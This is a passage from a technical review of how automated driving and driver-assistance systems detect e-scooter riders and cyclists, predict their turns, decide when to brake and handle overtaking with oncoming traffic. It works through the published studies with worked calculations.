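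| Class | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 | 0.629 |
| Cyclist | 0.332 | 0.725 | 0.932 | 0.813 |
| E-scooter rider | 0.499 | 0.816 | 0.950 | 0.889 |

E-scooter riders had the highest score at every size. This suggests that a camera-based detector can learn to distinguish them from pedestrians despite their resemblance, at least at close range and in good light, if it has a separate class for them and several thousand examples. But most of the images show daylight and good weather in one city, and the camera was at handlebar height, often on paths that cars cannot use, so a windscreen camera cannot be expected to do equally well at night.

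The weak scores for small objects are also more serious than they look. "Small" means an area below 96 × 96 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. With a camera that covers 34° to each side, like those behind Haus's recordings, an e-scooter rider falls below that size at about 15 m when seen from behind and about 21 m when seen from the side. The example car needs 15 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it has to recognise a crossing rider who is still small or only just medium-sized in the image, although Rasch and Pai observe that distant road users usually pose less immediate risk. Sharper cameras and narrower lenses increase the distance at which a rider becomes "small".

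Little research on the subject has been published, though carmakers and their suppliers may know more than they publish. *Towards Autonomous Riding* (2025), a review of intelligent two-wheelers by Hassanin, Alsheikh and colleagues, counted no more than ten papers on detecting riders and e-scooters in three years, nearly all based on YOLO or something similar. The other review of that year, *Machine Learning in Micromobility* (2025), cites the same studies by Apurv, Chen, Sabri and their colleagues. Rasch and Pai, who depart from YOLO by using a transformer, still described the research as limited in March 2026, and the four earlier e-scooter studies they discuss are the four described above. The count of ten therefore still seems about right. It may even be too high, because some of the work concerns hazards to the e-scooter itself, as in *Real-Time Roadway Obstacle Detection for Electric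 Scooters Using Deep Learning* (2025).

### What radar can add

Radar can pick up a difference that a camera may miss, because it measures movement within a person's outline. Each moving part shifts the echo's frequency by its own amount:

frequency shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength.

At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so each metre per second of speed towards or away from the radar adds about 510 Hz of Doppler shift. A rigid object produces one main shift. Swinging legs and turning wheels add smaller shifts around it, which engineers call micro-Doppler.

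Microwaves & RF's *Algorithms to Antenna* describes a simulated cyclist with five reflecting parts: the frame and rider, the pedals, the legs, the front wheel and the rear wheel. A pedal on a 17 cm crank turning 70 times a minute moves at 1.25 m/s relative to the bicycle, which can raise or lower the Doppler shift by about 640 Hz. The wheels spread the echo over a wider range of frequencies because the top of a rolling wheel moves at twice the rider's speed, while the point touching the road is momentarily still.

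An e-scooter rider stands still on the deck, so the radar picks up no pedals or moving legs, only a steady echo from the body and a weaker one from the two small wheels. Pedestrians have to swing their legs to move forward, so a person-sized echo at 20 km/h with no leg movement points to an e-scooter. It could also come from a cyclist who has stopped pedalling, but confusing those two is less dangerous than mistaking the rider for a pedestrian, because their speeds are similar.

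The rider's radar signature is clearest from directly behind or in front, because radar registers only movement towards or away from the sensor. A rider crossing at 20 km/h on a collision course with the example car is 22° off the car's direction of travel, so only 37% of any forward and backward leg movement appears in the echo. Radar therefore has less to distinguish the rider by on crossing paths, where an e-scooter's speed matters most.

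### How e-scooter riders behave in traffic

Knowing that someone is on an e-scooter gives a system only a rough idea of their speed. The 23 participants in *Watch Out E-scooter Coming Through* rode rental e-scooters, limited to 20 km/h, along a set route in Melbourne. Privately owned models can be much faster, and Gilroy and colleagues cite speeds of up to 45 km/h. The Melbourne riders averaged 18.1 km/h in a cycle lane, 17.1 km/h on the road and 16.7 km/h on a path shared with pedestrians, so a system cannot assume that someone on a shared path is moving at walking pace.

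The speed limit also affected how riders interacted with others. In the cycle lane, most cyclists used the oncoming lane to overtake the e-scooter riders, and no e-scooter rider overtook a cyclist. Speeds were steadiest there, with about four marked changes per rider, compared with eight on the shared path and ten on the road. Predicting that a rider will keep the same speed should therefore work best in a cycle lane.

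Turns are harder to anticipate because most shared e-scooters have no indicators, and taking a hand off the handlebar to signal can make the rider lose control. Some participants signalled by hand anyway, but a system that relies on arm signals will miss many turns. A raised hand can also mean something else, as when one rider told an oncoming driver to stop. The study took place around a park, and the participants' high-visibility jackets may have made other people more careful around them.

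### Simulating an encounter between a car and an e-scooter

Dangerous encounters are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic. In *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Mathew, He and colleagues (2026) found no collision or near-collision with an e-scooter in about 10 hours of camera, lidar and GPS data from driving in Indianapolis. They therefore rebuilt a real 25-second encounter in the driving simulator CARLA and shifted its timing so that the car and the rider would meet. The car travelled at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), and the rider crossed in front of it at 4.0 to 4.8 m/s.

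To let the rider react, they used a social force model, which treats a person as a point pushed around by forces:

total force = F_destination + F_car

F_destination = k · (v_desired − v_rider)

F_car = A · e^(−b · d) · n

The first force pulls the rider towards a desired velocity, which points at the destination and shrinks as the rider nears it. The second pushes the rider away from the car, where d is the distance from a reference point on the car to the rider and n is the unit vector in that direction. Dividing the total force by the combined mass of the rider and e-scooter gives the acceleration. Mathew and colleagues set k to 100 N·s/m, A to 100 N, b to 3.5 per metre and the desired speed to 5 m/s.

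Mathew and colleagues ran five variants. In three, the car kept its speed and hit the rider, whether the rider repeated the recorded path, reacted to the car as a "normal" rider, or reacted as an "aggressive" one. In the other two, the car could brake, and it avoided both the normal and the aggressive rider. They conclude that a car without collision avoidance will hit even a rider who tries to get away.

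That conclusion depends heavily on the chosen numbers. At a distance of one metre, the push from the car is only 3 N, which would accelerate a rider and e-scooter weighing 90 kg at 0.03 m/s². Even at zero distance, the acceleration would be only 1.1 m/s², half the deceleration that riders on the light e-scooter achieved when braking on a sudden command. The "normal" rider therefore hardly reacts at all, and the settings make a collision almost inevitable. The aggressive rider is harder to interpret, because the paper first describes this rider as not responding to the car and later as having stronger avoidance forces. Mathew and colleagues suggest calibrating the model with more recordings of real riders.

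The two successes say little about ordinary driver assistance either. The simulated car braked whenever the rider was ahead and closer than a safe distance,

safe distance = the larger of v² ÷ (2a) and T · v, plus a buffer,

where v is the car's speed, a its maximum deceleration and T a time gap. The paper gives T as 5 seconds in one place and 2 seconds in another. With 2 seconds and the 3 m buffer, the car starts braking at 14 m, although a car with good brakes can stop from 20 km/h in 3.4 m. The rule also ignores the rider's speed. A car following an e-scooter at a steady distance of 10 m, with both at 20 km/h, would brake hard even though it was not getting any closer.

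## Predicting whether a cyclist will turn

A system can track and classify a cyclist without error and still predict the wrong path. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist from behind near a junction, in a country that drives on the right. The cyclist is riding near the kerb. If the cyclist goes straight on, the car passes safely, but the cyclist may instead turn left across the car's path. Until the turn begins, the cyclist's track looks the same in both cases.

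### The error of a straight-line forecast

The simplest way to predict a cyclist's trajectory is to assume constant velocity. If a cyclist at speed v starts a turn of radius R, the distance from the predicted line after t seconds is

distance off the line = R · (1 − cos(v · t ÷ R)),

with the angle in radians. At 20 km/h and a radius of 10 m, the cyclist is 0.4 m off the line after 0.5 seconds, 1.5 m after 1 second and 5.6 m after 2 seconds. The error at first grows with the square of the time, so it is small exactly when the system needs to notice it.

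Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and would pass the cyclist with 1.5 m between them. If the cyclist turns, they enter the car's path after 1.0 second and reach the middle of it after 1.27 seconds. If the car would reach that point at the same moment, it must trigger the brakes 1.07 seconds earlier to stop in time. That is 0.2 seconds after the turn begins, when the cyclist has moved 6 cm sideways. Slowing down just enough to let the cyclist clear the path takes less braking and extends the deadline to roughly 0.35 seconds after the turn begins, when the cyclist has moved 19 cm.

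Cyclists riding straight also drift sideways by a few centimetres, and cameras measure position imperfectly. A system that relies on sideways movement alone therefore recognises a turn too late and needs an earlier sign of it.

### A model that switches between riding straight and turning

Kooij, Flohr and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Based Path Prediction for Targets with Switching Dynamics*, studied this situation with a stereo camera in a moving car. They started from a linear dynamical system, a standard description of motion:

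X_t = A · X_(t−1) + B · ε_t

Y_t = C · X_t + η_t

X_t is the cyclist's true state (position and velocity) in video frame t, and Y_t is the measured position. The matrix A advances the state by one frame, and C extracts the position from the state. The random terms ε and η represent irregular riding and measurement error, and B determines which parts of the state the irregularities affect. A Kalman filter, the usual algorithm for such a system, predicts the next position, compares it with the measurement and corrects its estimate of the state.

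A single matrix A describes one kind of motion. Kooij and colleagues therefore let it depend on a mode M_t, which is either "straight" or "turning":

X_t = A(M_t) · X_(t−1) + B · ε_t.

The state now consists of the position and two velocities, one for riding straight and one for turning. In each frame, the position changes by the velocity for the current mode. The model thus approximates a turn as a straight line at an angle.

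Switches are rare, so the basic version gives them a small fixed probability per frame. It then recognises a turn only after several measured positions have contradicted straight riding. To anticipate the turn, Kooij and colleagues made the probability of switching depend on the circumstances, Z_t:

P(M_t | M_(t−1), Z_t).

Z_t has four parts, each either true or false:

- The cyclist is in the part of the junction where a turn can begin.
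- The cyclist is raising an arm.
- The cyclist has raised an arm at some point, so the signal still counts after the hand returns to the handlebar.
- The situation is critical, meaning that the car would reach a turning cyclist within about two seconds.

The software estimates these from three measurements. A map gives the distance to the junction, and the two speeds give the time until the car catches up. An arm detector compares the cyclist's outline with arm-shaped templates near the shoulder and returns a score between 0 and 1. In each frame, the software updates the probability of every combination of mode and circumstances:

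new probability ∝ predicted probability × likelihood of the measured position × likelihood of the three cue measurements.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software scales the results so that they add up to 1. With two modes, the number of possible histories doubles with every frame and would reach 65,536 after one second at 16 frames per second. The software avoids this by merging the histories after each frame into one normal distribution for each mode.

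To forecast one second ahead, the software repeats the prediction step 16 times without new measurements. Each predicted position also gives a distance to the junction, so the forecast can include the place where a turn would begin. In one recording, the software detected a raised arm more than four seconds before the turn but still predicted straight riding because the junction was too far away. Once the cyclist reached the junction, the predicted position moved to the left and its uncertainty grew.

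### What the cues added

Kooij and colleagues made 42 recordings at one junction and told both the driver and the cyclist what to do. In 13 recordings, the cyclist signalled and turned. In 10, the car was close and the cyclist went straight on without signalling. In another 12, the car was further away and the cyclist did not signal, but turned in six and went straight on in six. In the remaining seven, the cyclist turned in front of a close car without signalling. The researchers never trained the model on those seven.

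The cues were therefore enough to tell whether the cyclist would turn in 23 of the 35 other recordings. Every cyclist who raised an arm turned, and no cyclist turned in front of a close car without raising an arm. The experiment tests how well software can use a reliable signal, but it doesn't show how reliable signals are in traffic.

The main score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the cyclist's actual position one second later. Higher scores are better, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a density about 2.7 times as high. The score penalises a confident wrong forecast much more than an uncertain one. The scores are averaged over forecasts made from about one second before the turn starts to one second after.

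| Situation | Two modes with cues | Two modes without cues | One mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car close, no signal, straight on | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Car close, signal, turn | −2.38 | −2.77 | −16.66 |
| Car further away, signal, turn | −2.36 | −3.19 | −22.75 |
| Car further away, no signal, either outcome | −2.28 | −2.22 | −14.88 |

Most of the improvement comes from the separate mode for turning. The cues add a smaller gain, and they add nothing when the cyclist gave no signal and the car was further away. When the car was close and the cyclist signalled, the cues reduced the average error by up to 0.41 m. The reduction peaked about 0.3 seconds after the start of the turn, and the advantage lasted for about 0.8 seconds. Just before the turn, the model with cues was slightly less accurate, because it had already begun to shift its forecast to the left.

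*Using road topology to improve cyclist path prediction* (Pool, Kooij and Gavrila, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that used the road layout but not arm signals. It combined separate filters for different directions at a junction. According to *Model-Based Prediction of Two-Wheelers*, the experiment used data from 108 cyclists and five directions (straight, half left, left, half right and right). Accuracy improved by up to 20% on sharp turns. Because the tracks were recorded in real traffic, this smaller figure may better indicate how much a map alone can contribute.

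### Replacing the modes with a recurrent network

The two modes are a human simplification, since real turns vary in radius and begin gradually. Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2019), in *Context-based cyclist path prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn the motion itself. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, here a list of 32 numbers called h_t. In each frame, it calculates

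u_t = W_enc · (y_t − W_dec · h_t),

where y_t contains the cyclist's latest change of position and the three cue measurements. W_dec converts the summary into the values that the network predicted for this frame, and W_enc prepares the difference for updating the summary. Both also add a learned constant, left out here. To look ahead, the software sets the difference to zero, as if each coming measurement matched its prediction, and adds up 16 predicted steps. The result is a normal distribution over the cyclist's future position.

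With so few recordings, a network can easily memorise individual tracks. Pool and colleagues reset the summary at random in 5% of training frames, so that the network could not identify a recording from its first few frames. Without this step, the log-likelihood fell from 0.81 to −0.61.

The first comparison with the switching model was uneven. The network had been trained directly to improve its forecasts, whereas Kooij and colleagues had estimated the switching model's values separately from labelled frames. In *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models* (2021), Pool, Kooij and Gavrila trained both models in the same way. They used 51 recordings, including nine in which the cyclist raised an arm and then went straight on. The last column below gives the results for these nine and the seven unsignalled turns in front of a close car.

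| Model | Average error after 1 s, cm | Log-likelihood, usual behaviour | Log-likelihood, misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching model, original values | 64 turning, 25 straight | −1.53 | −2.40 |
| Switching model, optimised | 39 turning, 23 straight | −0.12 | −1.14 |
| Recurrent network, all three cues | 34 turning, 31 straight | 0.81 | −11.48 |
| Recurrent network, distance to junction only | 34 to 35 overall | 0.68 | 0.42 |
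| Recurrent network, no cues | 49 overall | −0.42 | −9.47 |

For the usual behaviour, the optimised switching model and the network with all three cues both had an average error of 33 cm. The network had the better log-likelihood mainly because the switching model's predicted uncertainty was too high in turns. Any single cue reduced the network's error from 49 cm to 34 or 35 cm, and adding the other two reduced it by at most 2 cm more.

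An error of 33 cm is still large for this purpose. Kooij and colleagues point out that a change of 30 cm in a person's predicted sideways position can make the difference between predicting that they will be just inside the car's path and just outside it.

The network's forecasts for turning cyclists also began to improve sooner, about 0.6 seconds before the labelled start of the turn, while those of the optimised switching model recovered only around the start. A car at 50 km/h covers 8.7 m in that time. Pool and colleagues caution that the network did not necessarily detect the turn before a person could, because the cyclist's motion may have begun to change before the labelled start.

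### Newer predictors

Constant velocity remains a strong baseline for cyclists who are not turning at a junction. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2025), in *Great GATsBi*, filmed more than 25 cyclists on a circular track from a drone. Of four simple physical formulas, constant velocity had the lowest error at every horizon. Their own predictor combines all four with a network that takes account of up to five neighbouring cyclists. The table gives the average error over the whole forecast:

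| Length of forecast | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.11 m | 0.28 m | 0.55 m | 0.94 m |
| Great GATsBi | 0.07 m | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 0.75 m |

The predictor reduces the error by 20 to 34%, which is only 4 cm at one second. The errors are larger at the end of the three-second forecast, at 1.52 m and 1.26 m. Riehl and colleagues measured positions along and across the track, so a constant-velocity forecast followed the bend automatically. That forecast would do worse at a junction, where the cyclist's direction is not known in advance. The dataset is also small, with about 16,000 observations at 25 frames per second, equivalent to 11 minutes of riding by one person. It includes no cars or junctions. Riehl and colleagues recommend adding road layout because most fatal bicycle crashes happen at junctions and involve larger vehicles.

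Other researchers look for cues in the bicycle and the rider's posture. *SILM* (2025) locates nine points on each bicycle, including the handlebars, seat, pedals and wheels, and combines them with the track to infer whether the rider intends to turn. *Monocular Visual 8D Pose Estimation for Articulated Bicycles and Cyclists* (2025) estimates the position of a bicycle and its moving parts from a single camera, and suggests predicting road crossings as a future use.

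Some of these cues are small. The simple bicycle model that Riehl and colleagues use implies

tan(steering angle) = wheelbase ÷ turning radius.

The handlebar of a bicycle with a 1.1 m wheelbase turns by only 6° in the 10 m turn, which is hard to detect from behind. At 20 km/h, the rider also has to lean by about 17°, which should be easier to see. Both cues appear as the turn begins, before the cyclist has moved far sideways, but they give less warning than an arm signal.

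*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) develops the switching approach further by treating a moving target's goal as a hidden state that can change at any time and adjusting its model to the observed behaviour. Its method was more accurate than those it was compared with, but it is not specific to cyclists. Mathew and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper that predicts the paths of e-scooter riders and cyclists from their intentions, and one from 2025 that predicts several possible paths for each e-scooter rider.

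### Deciding when to brake

A forecast of several possible paths does not by itself tell the car what to do. Let P be the probability of a collision if the car does not brake. Braking is worthwhile when

P × cost of a missed crash > (1 − P) × cost of a false activation.

Solving for P gives the braking threshold:

P > cost of a false activation ÷ (cost of a false activation + cost of a missed crash).

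If a missed crash is 19 times as bad as a false activation, the threshold is 5%. A designer who worries more about false activations will set it higher. Kooij and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to avoid false activations, existing pedestrian systems relied mainly on a person's current position instead of a prediction.

The rule matters most at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. Before then, waiting for more evidence does little harm. Afterwards, braking can only make the collision less severe. For the turning cyclist, that last moment comes 0.2 seconds after the turn begins.

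Suppose there is a 2% chance that the cyclist will turn at just the wrong moment, and that a collision follows if the car does nothing. Cyclists who ride straight on appear to drift sideways with a standard deviation of 20 cm, including measurement error. If the cyclist is now d metres off the line, exactly as far as a turn would predict, the odds of a turn increase by a factor of

e^(d² ÷ (2 × 0.2²)).

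After 0.2 seconds, d is 6 cm and the factor is 1.05. The probability has risen from 2% to 2.1%, so the car does not brake. The probability reaches the 5% threshold after 0.42 seconds, when the cyclist is 28 cm off the line. By then, the car cannot stop in time, and it reaches the crossing point at 27 km/h. If the software had been certain of the turn, the car would have braked 0.22 seconds earlier and stopped.

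The costs and probabilities here are illustrative, and the calculation uses a single position measurement. A filter that combines several frames would react sooner, but the gain is limited because a cyclist's natural drift lasts for many frames and does not average out.

If the threshold for hard braking were lowered to 2%, the car would brake hard for nearly every cyclist in this position, and 49 out of 50 times it would not need to. Slowing gently early on is less disruptive. Suppose that it does a tenth as much harm as hard braking when it turns out to be unnecessary, and prevents a third of the harm when the cyclist does turn. The threshold for slowing gently is then about 1.6%, so the initial 2% chance of a turn is already high enough to justify it.

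### Cyclists who do not signal

However, many cyclists turn without raising an arm. The recordings by Kooij and colleagues cannot show how many, because the cyclist in them was following instructions.

For *BikeActions*, Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic in Munich from a bicycle fitted with a camera and two lidars. Their dataset has 62 samples of left signals, 67 of right signals and 271 of cycling without a signal. Signals make up 32% of the cycling samples, but this is not the share of cyclists who signal before turning, because the team sometimes followed people doing something of interest, favoured those who were clearly visible, and split a ride into separate samples whenever a cyclist raised or lowered an arm.

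The dataset is more useful for showing how long arm signals last. They averaged about three seconds, although that average excludes samples shorter than one second. A signal can therefore give a car much more warning than the 0.2 seconds that sideways movement gives. All recordings took place in daylight and dry weather, and a raised arm is harder to see at night. Signals are even less useful for predicting whether e-scooter riders will turn, because riders risk losing control when they signal.

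A model that uses cues such as a cyclist's signal can predict less accurately than one that ignores them. In the seven recordings where the cyclist turned in front of a close car without signalling, the original switching model had a log-likelihood of −14.33 with cues and −4.62 without. On average, the version with cues assigned the cyclist's actual position a probability density about 16,000 times lower. Kooij and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to an emergency strategy when a cyclist's behaviour does not fit the model. But the mismatch appears only once the cyclist has begun to leave the predicted path, when little time remains.

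In the 2021 comparison, the recurrent network with all three cues scored best for usual behaviour and worst for misleading cues. The optimised switching model's score fell far less when the cues were misleading. Pool and colleagues recommend the network if performance is all that matters, but a braking system has to work for cyclists who fail to signal, and the switching model does better in that case. The network that used only the distance to the junction did better still, because that distance doesn't depend on the cyclist's arm signals.

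Better training data may reduce the problem. In 2019, Pool and colleagues added the recordings with misleading cues to the training data and retested the networks on usual behaviour. The log-likelihood of the network that used the arm signal and the distance to the junction rose from 0.57 to 0.93, the highest of any version. Examples of unusual behaviour can therefore improve forecasts of usual behaviour, probably because they give the network more turns to learn from.

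The result of the braking example depends heavily on the assumed signalling rate. Suppose the arm detector wrongly reports a signal for 1% of cyclists who ride straight on.

| Assumption about signals | Chance of a turn before any sideways movement | Car decides to brake | Speed at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of turning cyclists signal, and this one does | 50% | Before the turn | 0 km/h |
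| Software ignores signals | 2% | 0.42 s after the turn starts | 27 km/h |
| Half of turning cyclists signal, but this one does not | 1% | 0.49 s after | 30 km/h |
| 90% of turning cyclists signal, but this one does not | 0.2% | 0.58 s after | 35 km/h |

The more heavily the software relies on cyclists to signal before turning, the later it brakes for one who turns without signaling. Data in which every cyclist signals before turning in front of a car would cause this delay. A raised arm is good evidence of a turn, but developers need to measure how often cyclists signal in real traffic before software treats a lowered arm as evidence that a cyclist will ride straight on.

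### Choosing a manoeuvre by expected injury

When a car can no longer avoid hitting a cyclist, it may still be able to limit their injuries. VIRTUS, a German research project described in idw's *Smart Vehicle Technology Aims to Reduce Injury Risks for Pedestrians and Cyclists* (2026), is developing a system that brakes and steers to minimise harm in such collisions. The Fraunhofer Institute for High-Speed Dynamics coordinates the project and shares €1.6 million in federal funding with Technische Universität Berlin and Chemnitz University of Technology.

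The algorithm combines sensor data, the vehicle's movement and the predicted movement of the pedestrian or cyclist to find the strategy with the lowest risk of injury. In general terms, such a system compares the expected injury for each manoeuvre:

expected injury = sum over possible paths of (probability of the path × injury if the car makes this manoeuvre).

This bases the penalty for a crash on how the car hits the person, instead of giving every crash the same penalty. Steering requires a more certain forecast than braking. If the cyclist is turning left across the car's path, steering right may take the car behind them, but if they are riding straight on, it steers the car into them.

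Suppose braking in a straight line leads to an injury score of 3 if the cyclist turns and 0 if they ride on, while braking and steering right leads to a score of 1 if they turn and 8 if they ride on. Steering then gives a lower average score only if the probability of a turn is above 80%. VIRTUS limits the new function to collisions that can no longer be avoided. The probability of a turn should be high in those cases, but the software still has to identify them correctly.

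An earlier project, ATTENTION, found in virtual tests that targeted steering and braking could reduce the risk of injury to pedestrians and cyclists. Over three years, the VIRTUS project will test whether this works under realistic conditions. At the Berlin test facility, people will interact with the control system and realistic hardware without being exposed to real traffic. The Chemnitz team will study how pedestrians and cyclists behave, and how drivers respond when the car takes over the steering.

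## Overtaking a cyclist when another car is coming

The forecasts described so far treat only the cyclist's next move as uncertain. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-lane road and another car comes the other way, three people choose their paths, and each choice changes what is sensible for the other two. The overtaking driver could hit the cyclist from behind, sideswipe them while passing, or hit the oncoming car head-on. Reducing one of these risks often increases another.

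### How much road the manoeuvre needs

Suppose a car at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) begins to overtake from 20 m behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h (5.6 m/s). The car has to gain 40 m on the cyclist: 20 m to draw level, about 6 m for the lengths of the bicycle and the car, and 14 m before it moves back into its lane. It gains 13.9 m every second, so

time needed = 40 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 2.9 seconds.

In that time the car covers 56 m. An oncoming car at 70 km/h covers another 56 m, so it must be at least 112 m away when the overtaking starts. At exactly 112 m, the two cars would meet just as the first one got back into its lane. Kovaceva found in *Understanding and modelling car drivers overtaking cyclists* (2019) that drivers in everyday European traffic had an average of 1.8 seconds left before meeting the oncoming car when they finished passing. At these speeds, a 1.8-second margin adds 70 m, for a total of 182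 m.

A driver who first slows to the cyclist's speed needs even more room. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 km/h, it takes 6.3 seconds to gain the same 40 m on the cyclist, so the oncoming car must be at least 198 m away. Slowing down first is safer only if the driver then waits for the oncoming car to pass.

The available width also matters. Suppose each lane is 3.6 m wide and the cyclist takes up the space between 0.3 and 0.9 m from the edge of the road. Many European countries require drivers to leave at least 1.5 m when passing a cyclist. A car 1.8 m wide that leaves a 1.5 m gap extends 0.6 m over the centre line. An oncoming car of the same width can still pass with 1.2 m to spare.

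### The cyclist swerves round a pothole

Now let the cyclist move 0.8 m to the left to avoid a pothole, just as the car begins to overtake. The car will draw level 1.4 seconds later, and its driver can do one of three things:

- **Drop back.** The car is 50 km/h faster than the cyclist, so with the brakes and delay assumed earlier it needs 15 m to match the cyclist's speed. It is 20 m behind, which leaves 0.4 seconds to decide. An automatic system might manage this, but drivers take at least half a second to react.
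- **Steer further left.** Moving over by another 0.8 m keeps the clearance at 1.5 m but puts the car 1.4 m over the centre line. The oncoming car then has only 0.4 m to spare, so its driver has to brake or move onto the verge. Braking helps little at this stage. If the oncoming driver starts braking at 3 m/s² one second after the swerve, the gap between the cars is only 5 m larger by the end of the manoeuvre.
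- **Keep the same course.** The oncoming driver then doesn't have to react, but the cyclist's clearance drops to 0.7 m.

The cyclist may also react to the sound of a car close behind by moving back to the right as soon as they are past the hole, which would make steering further left unnecessary. Or they might stay out because there is a second hole. A system that predicts each person separately will miss most of these interactions, because the overtaking driver has no reason to steer left unless the cyclist swerves, and the oncoming driver has no reason to brake unless the overtaking driver steers left.

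### What drivers do

Researchers at Chalmers have studied how drivers overtake cyclists when another car is coming, both on a test track and on public roads. They divide overtaking into four phases: approaching, steering away, passing and returning. In "flying" overtaking, the driver hardly slows down. In "accelerative" overtaking, the driver slows behind the cyclist, often to let an oncoming car pass, and then speeds up again.

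In *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking*, Rasch, Åkerberg Boda and colleagues (2020) had drivers on a test track overtake a robot cyclist while an inflatable car on a robot platform approached. The cyclist rode either nearer the edge of the lane or nearer the middle. When the driver was two seconds behind the cyclist, the oncoming car was either six or nine seconds away. Safety margins for every type of collision shrank when the oncoming car was closer, and also when the cyclist rode nearer the middle of the lane. In both cases drivers were more likely to slow down and wait. Rasch (2023) reports in *Drivers overtaking cyclists and pedestrians* that the oncoming car had the larger effect.

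Two driving-simulator studies found that oncoming traffic affects how drivers overtake cyclists. In *Influence of oncoming traffic on drivers’ overtaking of cyclists*, more drivers waited when the oncoming car was fewer seconds away. In *Modelling overtaking strategy and lateral distance in car-to-cyclist overtaking on rural roads*, 37 drivers overtook cyclists 259 times with oncoming traffic and waited in 91 of those cases.

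Drivers on a track or in a simulator know that someone is watching them, so *Drivers overtaking cyclists in the real-world* (Kovaceva, Nero and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of ordinary driving from UDRIVE, a European project that equipped 120 cars with cameras and other sensors. Drivers again left cyclists less room when another car was coming. Age, sex and how much drivers liked thrills made no significant difference.

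Rasch, Tarakanov and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers passing cyclists*, instead placed four sensors beside a rural road in Mölndal, Sweden, and recorded traffic for seven days. The speed limit was 70 km/h, and the straight had a bend at each end. The table compares the 81 overtakings recorded there with two sets from Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, one from the test-track experiment and the other from rural roads near Valencia, Spain.

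| Setting | Overtakings | With an oncoming car | Mean speed of the car, km/h | Mean clearance, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | 104 | 65% | 47 | 2.22 |
| Valencia | 100 | 18% | 69 | 1.88 |
| Mölndal eastbound, drivers could see 447 m ahead on average | 18 | 50% | 76 | 2.26 |
| Mölndal westbound, drivers could see 198 m ahead on average | 63 | 33% | 65 | 1.70 |

In Mölndal, the fitted coefficients imply that drivers leave about 0.7 m less clearance when an oncoming car is 50 m away than when the road is empty and they can see 200 m ahead. An oncoming car 200 m away makes almost no difference. With no car in sight, drivers also left less clearance when they couldn't see as far ahead, presumably because a car might appear. The evidence for this is weaker, because how far drivers could see varied almost entirely between the two directions of travel, which also differ in slope and road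 markings.

In 37% of the Mölndal overtakings, the driver left less than 1.5 m. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the sensors located cars with an error of about 0.4 m and overestimated the width of bicycles by 27 cm. Sweden sets no minimum distance in metres. Germany requires 1.5 m in towns and 2 m elsewhere. A poster by Leschik, Zhang and colleagues cites an analysis of 8,000 overtakings in Germany, in which drivers left too little room in 50% of cases in towns and about 80% outside them.

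Rasch interprets the pattern as drivers accepting a higher risk of sideswiping the cyclist to reduce the risk of a head-on crash. Ratings of perceived safety fit this interpretation. On the test track, 18 drivers rated their discomfort after each overtaking, and near Valencia eight cyclists pressed a button to rate the risk each time a car passed them. The drivers' ratings depended mainly on whether a car was coming and how soon it would arrive, while the cyclists' ratings depended on clearance and speed. The coefficients of Rasch and colleagues imply that a cyclist needs about 16 cm more clearance to feel equally safe when the car is 10 km/h faster, but drivers in Kovaceva's data gave only about 10 cm more. Both groups of raters were small, and all eight cyclists were young men, but a system that acts only when the driver feels uncomfortable would permit many passes that feel unsafe to cyclists.

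### Predicting road users together

Joint prediction means forecasting several road users at once, so that each one's move depends on the others'. Suppose the overtaking car (A) and the oncoming car (B) both want to use the stretch of road beside the cyclist, and each is 50% likely to go first. A system that predicts them separately multiplies the two probabilities:

P(A goes and B goes) = P(A goes) × P(B goes) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

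In practice, drivers watch each other, and one of them nearly always gives way. A joint prediction therefore uses the probability that B goes *given that* A goes:

P(A goes and B goes) = P(A goes) × P(B goes | A goes).

If an oncoming driver insists on going first in only 2% of cases where the other car has pulled out, the result is 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%.

| Outcome | Separate prediction | Joint prediction |
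|---|---|---|
| Both go | 25% | 1% |
| Only A goes | 25% | 49% |
| Only B goes | 25% | 49% |
| Neither goes | 25% | 1% |

Each car still goes in 50% of cases in both columns. A test that scores the forecast for each road user separately would therefore rate the two systems as equally good, although one predicts 25 times as many conflicts. Researchers have to score combinations of what the road users do to tell the systems apart.

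With the cyclist (C) included, the formula becomes

P(A, B, C) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | A, C).

The order used here is the cyclist's swerve, then the overtaking driver's response to it, then the oncoming driver's response to both. This order is just for convenience, because the rule holds in any order. The amount of computation is a bigger difficulty. If the software considers six possible paths for each of the three road users, it has to assess 216 combinations.

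For a car deciding whether to pull out, the figure that matters is P(B goes | A goes). Separate prediction puts it at 50%, so the car would hardly ever overtake. Joint prediction puts it at 2%, but that figure assumes that the oncoming driver is paying attention. If one in ten oncoming drivers is distracted and goes first half the time regardless, it rises to

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.

Joint prediction can therefore make a car too bold if the training data contain few people who failed to react.

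The overtaking studies are of little help to developers with this, because most of them measure how the overtaking driver responds to the oncoming car but not how the oncoming driver responds. On the test track, the oncoming car was a robot that kept to 40 km/h whatever the overtaking driver did. In Mölndal, oncoming cars were often outside the sensors' range, so the researchers estimated their positions by assuming a steady 70 km/h.

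*A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) identifies the same gap in research on overtaking in general. It models the decision with drift diffusion, a method from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit for "go" or "wait":

new evidence = old evidence + drift × time step + random noise.

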